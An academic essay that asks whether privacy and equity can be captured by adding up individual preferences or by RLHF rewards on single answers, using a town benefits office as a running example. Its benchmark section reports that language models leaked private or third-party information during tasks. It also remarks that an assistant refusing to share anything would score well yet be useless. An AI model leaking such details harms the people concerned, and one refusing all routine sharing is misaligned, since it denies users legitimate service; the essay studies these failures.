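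A survey could measure common value quite well, and public value looks much like an ordinary public good. Collective value is harder to measure by counting individual choices, because the option a person wants may not exist. Suppose a town's benefits office lets applicants decide whether to share their bank statements. If 95% of them agree, officials may wonder what the other 5% are hiding. An applicant who refuses keeps her statement private, but she still reveals something about herself by refusing.

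Calling privacy a social value doesn't always strengthen the case for protecting it. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whom Solove discusses, describes privacy as a licence that society grants for certain acts, and he thinks it should sometimes give way to the common good. On that view, a town that wanted to catch benefit fraud could decide that the licence covered too much.

### Who may pass what to whom

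Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, gave the most influential account of privacy as a standard for institutions. She holds that privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it be secret or under their control. To state such a norm, one must specify who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it moves (the "transmission principle").

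In the case of the man who asks the town's assistant whether the family next door has applied for rent relief, the information is about the family, the sender is the benefits office, and the recipient is a neighbour. The family told the office in confidence so that it could assess their claim, and answering the neighbour would break the norm of confidentiality. But if the office pays rent relief directly to landlords, it can tell the family's landlord the same fact without breaking any norm, so the fact can't be classified as public or private in itself.

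A norm of this kind differs from a preference in what can change it. The family can release the office from its duty by giving permission, because permission is part of the norm's terms, but curious neighbours can't, however many there are and however much they would enjoy the answer.

Existing norms are sometimes bad, and a theory that simply endorsed them would be very conservative. If the office had always told husbands about their wives' finances, that would not make the practice right. In *Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2013) therefore describes the ideal as respect for norms that promote the ends and values internal to a social context. This standard helps only if people agree about those ends. If half the residents think the benefits office exists to help people in need and the other half think it exists to ration money, they will probably disagree about the bank statements too.

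Preferences also have a place in the theory. Course slides on *Contextual Integrity* (2025) list what to consider when a norm is unclear or contested: first the interests and preferences of the affected parties, then ethical and political principles and the purposes of the setting. So a defender of aggregation can ask people which norms they want, as long as the affected parties are included.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen considers people who are never asked for consent because they have no part in the exchange. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen 2021) distinguishes vertical relations, between a person and whoever collects her data, from horizontal relations, among people who share a trait that the data reveal. Consent forms and privacy rights deal with vertical relations. In a shorter essay for the LPE Project, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen imagines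 agreeing to let Google collect her data, with perfect consent and even for a wage. Google could still use what it learns to profile other women, other cat lovers and other people who let their phone batteries die.

Suppose 500 residents volunteer their records to a contractor, who discovers that people who ring the benefits office late at night often fall behind on their rent. The contractor can now flag a woman who rang once at ten at night and never volunteered her records. Every volunteer gave valid consent, and perhaps none of them lost anything by it. The woman may welcome being flagged if the office uses the discovery to offer help early, but not if her landlord buys the list. Viljoen concludes that individual rights can't represent such effects, and that the public should have democratic control over the data that institutions produce and the purposes they produce it for.

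### The price of a secret that someone else has sold

Economists call effects on third parties externalities. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the externality that arises when one person's data reveal something about another. It measures a person's loss of privacy by how much better the data let a company guess a fact about her.

Take two sisters, Ruth and Dora, who run a café together, and a lender who wants to know how stretched each one's finances are. On a suitable scale, the average is 0 and the variance, which measures the lender's uncertainty about each sister, is 1. The two figures are jointly normal, meaning roughly that they follow bell curves and that the lender's best guess of one is proportional to the other. Their correlation is 0.9. If Ruth reveals that her figure is x, the lender's best guess of Dora's figure is 0.9x, and the variance that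 remains is

1 − 0.9² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

The lender has already removed 81% of its uncertainty about Dora without her saying anything, so refusing to disclose her own figure protects only the other 19%.

Suppose each sister would value her loss of privacy at $100 if the lender learned her exact figure, and at proportionally less if it learned less. If Ruth does not sell her figure, Dora will not sell hers for less than $100. Once Ruth has sold, Dora will accept $19, and Ruth would accept the same if she expected Dora to sell. The lender can then buy both figures for $38, although the sisters lose a total of $200 worth of privacy.

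Adding up the two sisters' asking prices values their privacy at $38, which is $162 too low. Each price correctly measures what that sister's own decision adds to her loss. But each sister loses $81 as soon as the other sells, whatever she does herself, so neither includes that $81 in her price.

The sale can go ahead even if it does more harm than good. If the lender gains $60 from knowing each figure, it makes $82 after paying the sisters $38, while they end up $162 worse off. Each sister would refuse $19 if she expected the other to refuse, so this result depends on the model's assumption that the lender can steer people towards the outcome it prefers. Without that assumption, the lender could still profit by paying Ruth $100 for her figure. It would gain $60 from what it learned about her and $48.60 from what it learned about Dora, who would lose $81 and get nothing.

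In Acemoglu and colleagues' own version, the data people sell are noisy, so the effect is smaller. If each sister values her privacy at v per unit of variance, her price when both sell is

v × (2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²))

where ρ is the correlation. With no correlation the price is 0.5v, and at 0.9 it is about 0.22v. Even so, at that correlation the company can profitably buy both sisters' data when each values her privacy at up to about 2.8 times what the information is worth to the company.

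They prove that the market works well if the data of everyone who values their privacy more than the company values their information is uncorrelated with everyone else's data. It fails when people who care a lot about privacy resemble people who don't, or when people who care moderately resemble one another. Competition between companies doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) extends the analysis to companies that pass on data they already hold. This can change the prices that other firms charge people who never dealt with the company that shared the data.

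The model shows how low prices for data could coexist with strong concern about privacy, but not how common this is. Lin (2021) provides experimental evidence for one part of the model. People's own taste for privacy, apart from any money they expected to lose, was worth an average of $0.14 to $2.37 per demographic fact. Individual valuations varied widely, and the people who cared most about privacy often valued their data more highly than the firm did. This evidence doesn't establish how closely those people resemble the ones who sell their data cheaply.

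### What people ask, pay and give away

Including privacy in a sum of preferences requires a number for how much each person values it, and researchers have had trouble finding a stable one. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. In the main comparison, every participant could end up with either a $10 card that left her purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked them to her name. The researchers varied only the starting point and the order in which they described the cards.

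| What the shopper was told | Share who took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| You have the $10 card and may swap it | 52.1% |
| Choose either card ($10 card described first) | 42.2% |
| Choose either card ($12 card described first) | 26.7% |
| You have the $12 card and may swap it | 9.7% |

The shoppers seem to have understood the offer, because 95.7% of a separate group chose a $12 anonymous card over a $10 identified one. Yet shoppers were much more likely to disclose their identity when anonymity would cost them $2 than when they already had it and were offered $2 to give it up. Acquisti and colleagues found this gap large compared with those in similar studies of consumer goods.

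A defender of aggregation can argue that the two groups who started without a card gave the fairest test, and about a third of them chose anonymity. That is a reasonable estimate for this mall and a $2 difference, though the order in which the options were described may have shifted it by 15 points (the difference was only marginally significant). A more serious problem is that real institutions have to choose a starting position. The benefits office must either keep applicants' records confidential until they agree to share them or share them until they object. If people put a higher price on privacy when they already have it, the town can't use those prices to decide who should start with it.

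People also make such choices for their friends. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, report an experiment run alongside the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at MIT. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Students also chose among wallets shown in random order, and the order affected which one they adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences.

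People do consider harm to others when deciding whether to sell their data. In an online experiment, *Keep them out of It!* (2025), Tim Friehe, Leonie Gerhards and Franziska Weber found people less willing to sell their data when the sale could expose someone else to a personalised price. According to King's College London's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants asked for about €0.60 more if the sale could cost the other person an expected €2. They made no distinction between certain harm and a 50% chance of it, which the researchers take as a sign that they were following a moral rule rather than weighing costs. If so, the €0.60 is a poor measure of what they believed, because people who think it wrong to expose someone else are not judging the harm to be about 30% as bad as that person does.

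Other experiments found similar shifts. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* reports that people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy gave their data away for small bonuses if they could avoid seeing the consequences. In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025), participants valued the privacy of a picture differently when it was part of a group picture. Some adjusted to what the others wanted, but participants pushed for their own preference when the content mattered to them.

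### Consent, taxes and cooperatives

The most familiar remedy is better consent, with clearer notices and fewer tricks. Athey and colleagues doubt that it will work, because telling the students more about the trade-offs did not bring their behaviour closer to their stated preferences. Friehe and colleagues had more success with a prompt to reflect on social norms, which cut willingness to sell by 10–12.5%. But even if Ruth is perfectly informed, she can consent only for herself. The lender could also ask for consent from Dora and everyone else whose finances resemble Ruth's, but if each of them had a veto, hardly any data could be shared, including the data that medical research needs.

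Economists would rather tax the harm. With a tax of $81 on each sale, Ruth and Dora would each ask for at least $100, more than the figures are worth to the lender, so neither sale would happen. Acemoglu and colleagues show that taxes fitted to each person can produce the best outcome, but call such taxes impractical because the authority would have to know how much each person minds losing privacy and who resembles whom. A single tax for everyone needs less information, but it may also block sales that hurt nobody.

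Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted mediator, who receives everyone's data and removes from the sellers' data whatever would predict people who have not sold. If only Ruth sells, the mediator passes on her figure minus 0.9 times Dora's. The result is uncorrelated with Dora's figure, but it removes only 19% of the lender's uncertainty about Ruth, because the rest of what Ruth's figure reveals is also information about Dora. Acemoglu and colleagues state that the buyer still learns as much about the sellers as before, which can't be true in this example. Dora must also trust the mediator with the figure she wanted to keep to herself.

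A data cooperative would let the sisters bargain together. They would ask for $200, and the lender, who can gain only $120, would not buy. This is the right result, and no tax office needs to know anything about the sisters to reach it. However, the cooperative must include everyone whose data are informative about its members. A larger cooperative would also face an ordinary aggregation problem, because it needs a rule for deciding when to sell, and a majority vote could override a few members who care far more than the rest, as with the bus timetable.

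An older school of economists sees much less need for correction. Acquisti and colleagues trace it to Richard Posner and George Stigler, who treated privacy as the deliberate concealment of mostly unflattering facts and expected people to conceal and disclose about the right amount. If Dora hides her debts, the lender may pass the cost of the risk on to more careful borrowers. Ruth's disclosure might then help those borrowers as well as hurt her sister.

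The story of Ruth and Dora is consistent with the view that privacy is only an individual interest. All the losses fall on individuals, and Acemoglu and colleagues judge every outcome by adding up what each person and the company gain or lose. The $38 was misleading because it added up what each sister asked for her own decision, not what she lost from both decisions. Someone who knew all the losses could add them. So the externality strongly supports the claim about data, gives little support to the claim about existence, and has no bearing on the claim about form.

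Nissenbaum would still disagree with the economist about the family next door, because telling the neighbour would break the norm of confidentiality even if it left nobody worse off.

### A guarantee that no single answer can show

Differential privacy gives the claim about form its clearest test, because it is an exact standard that computer scientists can prove a procedure meets. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The idea is that the results should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record had been different. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

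P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

If ε is 0, one person's record makes no difference to the output. The larger ε is, the more an output may reveal about a single record.

In 1965, Stanley Warner had already published a procedure that fits this definition, for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose the town wants to know how many tenants are behind on their rent. Each tenant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. He therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4.

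A tenant who is behind on rent says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who is not says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a tenant who is behind, and a "no" is three times as likely from one who is not, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the town initially put a tenant's chance of being behind at 20%, a "yes" raises it to about 43%, so he can still plausibly deny being behind.

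The town can nevertheless learn the total. If a share p of tenants are behind, the expected share of "yes" answers is

(3/4) × p + (1/4) × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

so if 350 of 1,000 tenants say "yes", the town can estimate that p is 0.2, or about 200 people.

A rater who looks at the answers can't tell whether the town used this procedure, because a form marked "yes" looks the same whether the tenant tossed a coin or confessed. The privacy guarantee concerns how likely each answer was and how likely it would have been if the facts had been different, so neither "yes" nor "no" is private in itself. Even many careful raters can't detect the guarantee by comparing single answers.

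A reward for single outputs can't single out the procedure either. Say the true mark earns a reward of a and the false mark earns b. A procedure that gives the true mark with probability q earns on average

q × a + (1 − q) × b

This is a straight line in q, so unless it is flat, it is highest at q = 0 or q = 1 and never at a value in between, such as 3/4. At q = 1 every tenant confesses, and at q = 0 every tenant lies, which is just as revealing once the town knows that they are lying. If raters instead favour "yes" from everyone, the reward leads to a procedure that always outputs "yes", which is perfectly private but gives the town no information.

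RLHF as developers practise it addresses this, because the penalty for departing from the base model keeps some randomness in the policy. Suppose an assistant sees a tenant's record and must produce the mark. Its base model outputs "yes" and "no" equally often whatever the record shows, and training gives a reward of 1 for the true mark and 0 for the false one. With β = ln 3, training triples the odds of the true mark, so the assistant gives it 3/4 of the time, as the tenant with the coin does.

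So a system trained on a single score can be differentially private. But the guarantee comes from the developers' choice of β and from a base model whose outputs don't depend on the record. If the developers raise β to 10, the odds of the true mark rise to about 22,000 to 1 and ε rises to 10, even though the raters and their comparisons stay the same. As with rights of Nozick's kind, someone has to impose the limit from outside the reward.

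A score for whole procedures would do better. An expert who could read the instructions for two surveys could rank the one with the coin above the one without, and a function that took ε as an input could reproduce her ranking. The claim about form therefore holds for scores attached to single outputs, but not for every possible score. Even a complete log of a year's answers would not be enough, because the standard also depends on the answers the assistant would have given if the underlying records had been different. Testers could simulate those answers, but a million clean runs would not rule out a leak that happens once in a billion, so being sure requires a proof about how the procedure works.

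Differential privacy nonetheless limits only what can happen to a person because of her own record, and it leaves her exposed to whatever others reveal. If Ruth's figure is in the lender's files and Dora's is not, no output can depend on Dora's record. Dora then has all the protection the definition can give her, yet the lender still removes 81% of its uncertainty about her. Viljoen and Acemoglu can explain her complaint, which differential privacy doesn't account for. Its designers accepted this limit deliberately. A study that shows that smoking causes cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium whether or not he took part, and a standard that ruled out such effects would rule out most useful research.

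### Testing language models on the norms

Nissenbaum's account is now the usual basis for testing how language models handle personal information, because researchers can turn its elements into scenarios. Hussain and colleagues summarise several such tests. In PrivacyLens, from 2024, leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it. CIMemories, from 2025, gave models a stored profile of an invented user and a series of tasks. The models frequently disclosed sensitive details that a task did not require.

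These tests mostly concern one person's information. Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 scenarios in which sharing something, such as a group photo, a calendar or meeting notes, would also expose somebody else. They tested eight open models on three skills. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% at naming the other people it concerned, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. Larger models judged appropriateness better, but rewording a question could change the result considerably.

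The models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do. Another weakness is that the correct answer was always yes to the question about shared ownership and always no to the one about appropriateness. An assistant that refused to share anything would get full marks on the second question but be useless in a benefits office, which has to pass information on every day. A fairer test would pair the scenarios, so that the same fact about a family's rent relief goes once to the neighbour and once to the landlord who is waiting for the payment.

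## Equity: a property of the whole distribution

If the town's assistant tells a man about his neighbours' rent relief, it breaks a privacy norm regardless of what it tells anyone else. Equity, though, can only be judged by comparing how people are treated. If the assistant promises a southern resident a streetlight repair in eight days, whether that is equitable depends on how long people in the north wait.

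*Treating Broome Fairly* explains this through the philosopher John Broome's theory, in which fairness means treating equal claims equally. We can't tell whether someone was treated fairly by looking at their share alone, just as we can't tell whether two people are equally rich by counting one person's money.

One answer can show that the districts are treated differently. If the assistant told the southern resident that the north always comes first, a rater could mark that answer down. But the rater would be reacting to what the answer reveals about both districts, and the assistant could stop mentioning the north without getting any streetlight repaired sooner.

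The town could solve this part of the problem by showing raters the records of both districts, but it would still have to combine its residents' gains and losses into one score. The usual method is to add them, and Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, drew his conclusion from the way people rank lotteries, meaning options with several possible results, each with its own probability. A ranking obeys expected utility theory if it orders lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem, it has three conditions:

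- The ranking of what is better for each person obeys expected utility theory.
- The ranking of what is better overall obeys it too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall value W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) gives the general form as

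W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

and notes that a weaker third condition is enough for it, namely that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone.

To see why, suppose that two people's utilities could be (3, 1) or (1, 3), and that these are equally good overall. A coin toss between them must be as good as either, because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, so for each of them it is exactly as good as (2, 2) for certain. By the third condition, (2, 2) is therefore no better overall than (3, 1). The same reasoning works for any two lists of utilities. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility equal to the average of their two utilities, and its overall value is the average of the two overall values, so W can't curve in favour of equal shares.

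Harsanyi's theorem leaves more room for equality than it seems to. Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities measure how people rank gambles, which may not be the same as how well off they are. Suppose utility is the square root of wellbeing, as it might be for people who are cautious about risk. Wellbeing levels of (9, 1) then give total utility of 3 + 1 = 4, while the equal division (5, 5) gives about 4.47, although total wellbeing is 10 in both cases. Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words, since "wellbeing" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one. Either way, an egalitarian who cares about unequal wellbeing may be able to accept the theorem, though it is harder to accept for someone who cares about equal chances.

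### One appointment and two claimants

The town has one repair appointment left this week. Nora in the north and Saul in the south have both lost their heating, need the repair equally and wrote in in the same minute. The assistant must offer the appointment to one of them.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this kind against Harsanyi. Most people think the town should toss a coin, which would give each claimant what Diamond called a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, set out the choice like this:

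| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | Nora gets the repair | Saul gets the repair |
| Choose Nora regardless | Nora gets the repair | Nora gets the repair |

The outcome is equally good whichever of them gets the repair, so the two rows are equally good however the coin lands. Expected utility theory then implies that they are equally good overall. Diamond's judgement that the first row is better contradicts this, so he rejects Harsanyi's second condition.

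A reward function has the same difficulty. If the assistant offers Nora the appointment with probability p, its expected reward is linear in p, as it was for the tenants who tossed a coin before answering. If the rewards for choosing either person are equal, p makes no difference, and a fair coin does no better than always choosing Nora. If choosing one person earns even slightly more, always choosing that person is best. A fair coin can therefore never be the only best policy.

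In RLHF, the penalty for departing from the base model breaks the tie in favour of the base model's existing odds, even if they are unfair. Suppose the base model learned from old records in which the north had priority, and offers Nora the appointment 90% of the time. Raters compare the two offers and rightly split evenly, so both offers get the same reward. Training changes the odds only where rewards differ, so the trained assistant still chooses Nora 90% of the time, whatever the value of β, and collecting more comparisons would not change this.

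For the reward to produce even odds, offering the appointment to Saul would have to score higher by ln 9 / β. With β = 1 the lead would have to be about 2.2, which would require 90% of raters to prefer offering it to Saul. With β = 10 a lead of 0.22 is enough, but a lead of 0.5 would give Saul the appointment 94% of the time. In each case the reward would have to misrepresent the raters' correct view that neither claim is better. A developer could more sensibly start from a base model that treats the two alike. Equal rewards would then preserve the even split, though the fairness would come from the base model rather than from anyone's comparisons.

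Another remedy is to make drawing lots an action the assistant can take. If it can offer the appointment to Nora, offer it to Saul, or call a program that draws lots, the third action can have the highest reward, and the ordinary method will train the assistant to choose it. So the limit depends on how the developers describe the options. But somebody has to add the third action, and raters have to see that the assistant used it.

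A utilitarian may doubt that the toss has any value of its own, and say that it is useful only because clerks have favourites. The argument for the toss also seems to require endless tosses, because once the coin has come down for Nora, the town again faces two people with equal claims and one appointment. Diamond's defender has to reply that Saul has already had his chance, which means judging the offer to Nora partly by what happened before it. That is a reasonable view of fairness, but it means that the result alone doesn't settle how good an outcome is.

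Bradley and Stefánsson consider whether a sum could favour the toss if people didn't value chances in the standard way. If a 50% chance of the repair is worth 0.6 to each claimant and the repair itself is worth 1, the toss is worth 1.2 in total and choosing Nora is worth 1. They find that the most commonly defended alternatives to expected utility theory can support Diamond's judgement only with rather ad hoc assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to everyone else's. Their own theory, in which people can care about chances for their own sake, does better. For the town, this would mean asking Nora and Saul how much they value a fair chance, because comparing the two offers doesn't reveal it.

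### What rewards for single answers can express

Evenness is also hard to reward when no lottery is involved. Suppose officials can interpret the town's rule about garden fences strictly or leniently. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as both districts get the same one.

Give the strict reading a reward of 0 in each district, and the lenient reading a reward of a in the north and b in the south. If the districts ask equally often, the four possible policies earn totals in these proportions:

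| Reading in the north | Reading in the south | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0 |
| Lenient | Lenient | a + b |
| Lenient | Strict | a |
| Strict | Lenient | b |

No values of a and b make both even policies score higher than both uneven ones. That would require 0 to be greater than both a and b. But if b is negative, a + b is less than a, so the assistant that is lenient to everyone scores worse than the one that is lenient only in the north.

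The difficulty comes from how reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Alamdari and colleagues write a policy's expected return as the sum, over every situation and action, of the action's frequency times its reward. A reward attached to single steps can't make the value of an answer in the north depend on what the assistant says in the south.

David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that rewards on single steps cannot express every task, whether tasks are specified as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, or rankings of whole courses of events. They also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied objectives that combine several reward functions, such as one for each group of residents. They found that a single reward function on single steps can express very few of these objectives apart from weighted sums.

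These results depend on what counts as a situation. If the assistant's input includes its latest ruling in the other district, a reward of 1 for matching that ruling and 0 for departing from it is enough. A developer can also score the complete record of the year's rulings. As with differential privacy, then, the claim about form holds only when each answer is scored separately.

### Sums, products and minimums

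Scoring an allocation by the sum of people's utilities ignores how equally they share. The utilities (2, 2) and (3, 1) both add up to 4. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities, so the equal allocation scores 4 and the unequal one 3. Max-min welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, which is 2 in the equal allocation and 1 in the unequal one. Raising one person's utility from 1 to 2 doubles the Nash product, while raising it from 2 to 3 increases the product by half, so the same gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the utilities' logarithms, and the logarithm is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as utility grows.

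The result depends on what the developer applies the formula to. Whichever way the assistant settles Nora and Saul's case, the outcome is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the product and the minimum are both 0. The coin scores higher only if the developer applies the formula to each person's chance of getting the repair. The product is then p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for the base model's split of 90 to 10. The developer can also apply the formula to a long record. Over 100 such weeks, an even division of appointments gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the base model's split gives 90 × 10 = 900.

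Harsanyi's theorem implies that either choice must violate one of his conditions. A product of expected utilities violates the second, which Diamond was willing to give up. A product of actual results can conflict with the Pareto principle for lotteries. Suppose the town can give two residents (2, 2) for certain or toss a coin between (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5). Each resident expects 2.75 from the toss, so both would choose it. But the product is 2.5 whichever way the coin lands and 4 for the certain option, so the town would refuse the toss. A defender of sums can fairly ask on whose behalf it would refuse. The town might answer that it would have to justify the outcome to whoever ends up with 0.5.

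To train on one of these objectives, developers fit a separate reward function for each group, measure how well each group does under the current policy, and adjust the policy. Under max-min welfare, each adjustment helps the group doing worst. Under Nash welfare, each adjustment weights a group's reward by one divided by its current average, so a group averaging 1 gets three times the weight of a group averaging 3. Each training step still uses a weighted sum, but the weights change as the groups' average rewards change.

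Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example of what developers lose by pooling everyone's comparisons first. Half the population values three options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data each option wins half its comparisons against each other option, so a single reward function can't pick out B as the compromise. If the records show who belongs to which half, developers can fit two reward functions, and then both Nash and max-min welfare rank B above A and C. (Giving A half the time and C half the time would also give each side an average of ½, so a developer who wants B itself has to score single results as well as averages.)

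Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on how far the resulting policy can fall short when data are limited. Their method estimates each group's rewards, works out how wrong the estimates could be, and chooses the policy with the highest welfare under pessimistic assumptions. It takes the list of groups and their weights as given, and it assumes that people report honestly. But a district that knows the town always helps whoever is worst off has a reason to exaggerate its hardship. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues found that procedures of this kind are not necessarily robust to strategic answers.

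The groups' preferences don't determine which formula to use. Suppose a repair crew can follow one of three schedules:

| Schedule | Utility in the north | Utility in the south | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern streets first | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Busy streets first | 5 | 3 | 8 | **15** | 3 |
| Strict rotation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 | **3.5** |

Each formula produces a different schedule from the same information. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat estimating preferences as a statistical problem and choosing the welfare rule as a normative one.

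Comparisons don't determine all the numbers used in the formulas. Adding 10 to every northern reward fits the data equally well. The sums all rise by 10, so their order stays the same, but the products become 20, 45 and 47.25, so strict rotation now ranks first under Nash welfare. Nash welfare does have the advantage that doubling one district's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But someone must still decide what counts as zero, perhaps the service that residents had before the assistant arrived. Max-min welfare requires more information, because the town has to know when a northerner and a southerner are equally well off.

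### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Nash and max-min welfare depend only on how well off people are, so a welfarist can accept either. Many ideas of equity depend on more than that. A town may want the fair coin for its own sake, or equal waiting times even if northerners mind waiting less. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argued in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that all such ideas have an unacceptable consequence, which is that they can favor a policy that makes everyone worse off.

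Their proof concerns a method, F, that gives a number to every complete description of the world. If F is not welfarist, there must be two states, x and y, such that each person is as well off in x as in y but F ranks x higher. Giving everyone in y a little more of some good that they all want, such as money, makes them all better off than in x. If F is continuous in that good, meaning that a tiny amount of it never makes the score jump, then F will still rank x above the improved version of y when the gift is small enough, even though everyone prefers the improved version.

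Suppose the town ranks outcomes by total money and adds 100 dollars if a fair draw decided who got the repair. Nora gets it either because she won a fair coin toss or because the clerk always chooses northerners, and the method affects nobody's wellbeing. If the town gives Nora and Saul 10 dollars each in the clerk's case, both are better off than with the coin toss. But these payments add only 20 dollars, less than the 100 for a fair draw, so the town must still rank the clerk's case as worse.

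In their reply to critics, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) say that anyone who endorses the Pareto principle must give up a number of other ideas. These include the principle that the punishment should fit the crime, the use of horizontal equity in tax policy, and the view that society should attend to people's capabilities instead of their utilities.

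The continuity condition leaves one gap. A town could rank states by wellbeing first and use fairness only to break exact ties. This method isn't welfarist, yet it never violates the Pareto principle, because the smallest gain for everyone outweighs any unfairness. It would also recommend a coin toss for Nora and Saul, whose claims are equal. But few people who care about equity would agree that giving everyone an extra cent matters more.

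Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) objected to the word "any" in a comment with the same title as Kaplow and Shavell's article, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. According to Kaplow and Shavell's reply, Fleurbaey and his coauthors accept the result for a single society with one set of utility functions. But social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strictly, also requiring the same formula to apply whatever utility functions people have. Ruling out different formulas for different societies takes further assumptions. For example, two towns could each judge outcomes by wellbeing alone, one by adding it up and the other by looking at the worst off, and their histories could explain the difference.

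Kaplow and Shavell agree but call the point irrelevant, because the principles they criticise depend on more than wellbeing within a single society. A rule that the punishment should fit the crime distinguishes between two regimes even if each person is equally well off under both.

A town with two districts shows why the comment matters more than this reply allows. Suppose the town judges each plan by the average wellbeing of its worse-off district. If everyone gains, both averages rise, so this standard respects the Pareto principle. In a town of four people, a plan that leaves both northerners at 8 and both southerners at 2 scores 2. A plan that leaves one person at 8 and one at 2 in each district scores 5, although the total is still 20. As long as nobody moves house, the standard depends only on how well off particular people are, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The town uses this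 formula because of how its districts are drawn, and a town with different districts would use another. Fleurbaey and colleagues wanted to keep that possibility open. But if the town insists on equal waiting times regardless of how waiting affects people's wellbeing, the theorem applies in full.

Sen had already argued that welfarism ignores information that matters. In an example he published in 1979, one person is hungry and has a utility of 4, while another eats well and has 10. Moving some food from the second to the first changes these numbers to 7 and 8. Suppose instead that nobody moves any food, but the hungry person is a sadist and society lets him torture the other. His pleasure brings him up to 7 and the victim's pain brings her down to 8. Since the utilities are the same, a welfarist who approves of sharing the food must also approve of the torture.

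Harsanyi would have left sadistic pleasures out of the calculation. That gives the right answer, but to exclude them we have to know what a pleasure is about as well as how large it is, which is the kind of information Sen said was missing. A welfarist can also reply that a victim of torture always loses more than 2 units. This is probably true, but it would be strange if our objection to torture depended on it.

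So the two sides can agree on the theorem and draw opposite conclusions. Kaplow and Shavell take the Pareto principle as fixed and reject non-welfarist values. Sen, who had used the liberal paradox to question that principle in 1970, would ask why it should always take priority. Kaplow and Shavell are more convincing than Sen when everyone knows all the facts and still prefers the less fair arrangement. If Saul knew about the clerk and still preferred the extra 10 dollars, it would be odd for the town to protect him from the bargain. Their case is weaker when an official only infers that everyone would prefer the money, because Saul may not know that he never had a chance.

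### Unfairness as a harm to someone

Broome's theory would let a welfarist keep the coin. Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, quotes Broome's view that unfairness is "plainly an individual harm", suffered by the person whose claim is neglected. If the clerk always chooses northerners, Saul loses the repair and also suffers this further harm. Suppose the repair adds 10 and the harm takes away 2. The coin then produces a total of 10 and the clerk's choice produces 8, so an ordinary sum favours the coin. Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't apply to this pair either, because Saul is not equally well off in the two cases.

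Value individualists should welcome this reply, because it explains why an uneven service is bad in terms of the lives of the people who get less than they are due. But Saul is harmed whether or not he knows it, so the harm may not show up in his ratings or stated satisfaction. To work out his utility, the town must first know how it treats everyone else with a similar claim and judge whether that is fair.

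The reply is also hard to fit into Harsanyi's theorem. To represent the value of the coin toss, we have to describe outcomes as "Nora gets the repair after a fair toss" and "Nora gets the repair because she always does". But the theorem assumes a ranking of all possible lotteries over outcomes, including one in which Nora is certain to get the repair after a fair toss, which is impossible because a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Diamond's case calls for careful descriptions of outcomes, but they doubt that this is enough, since it is unclear which descriptions will accommodate his judgement without contradiction.

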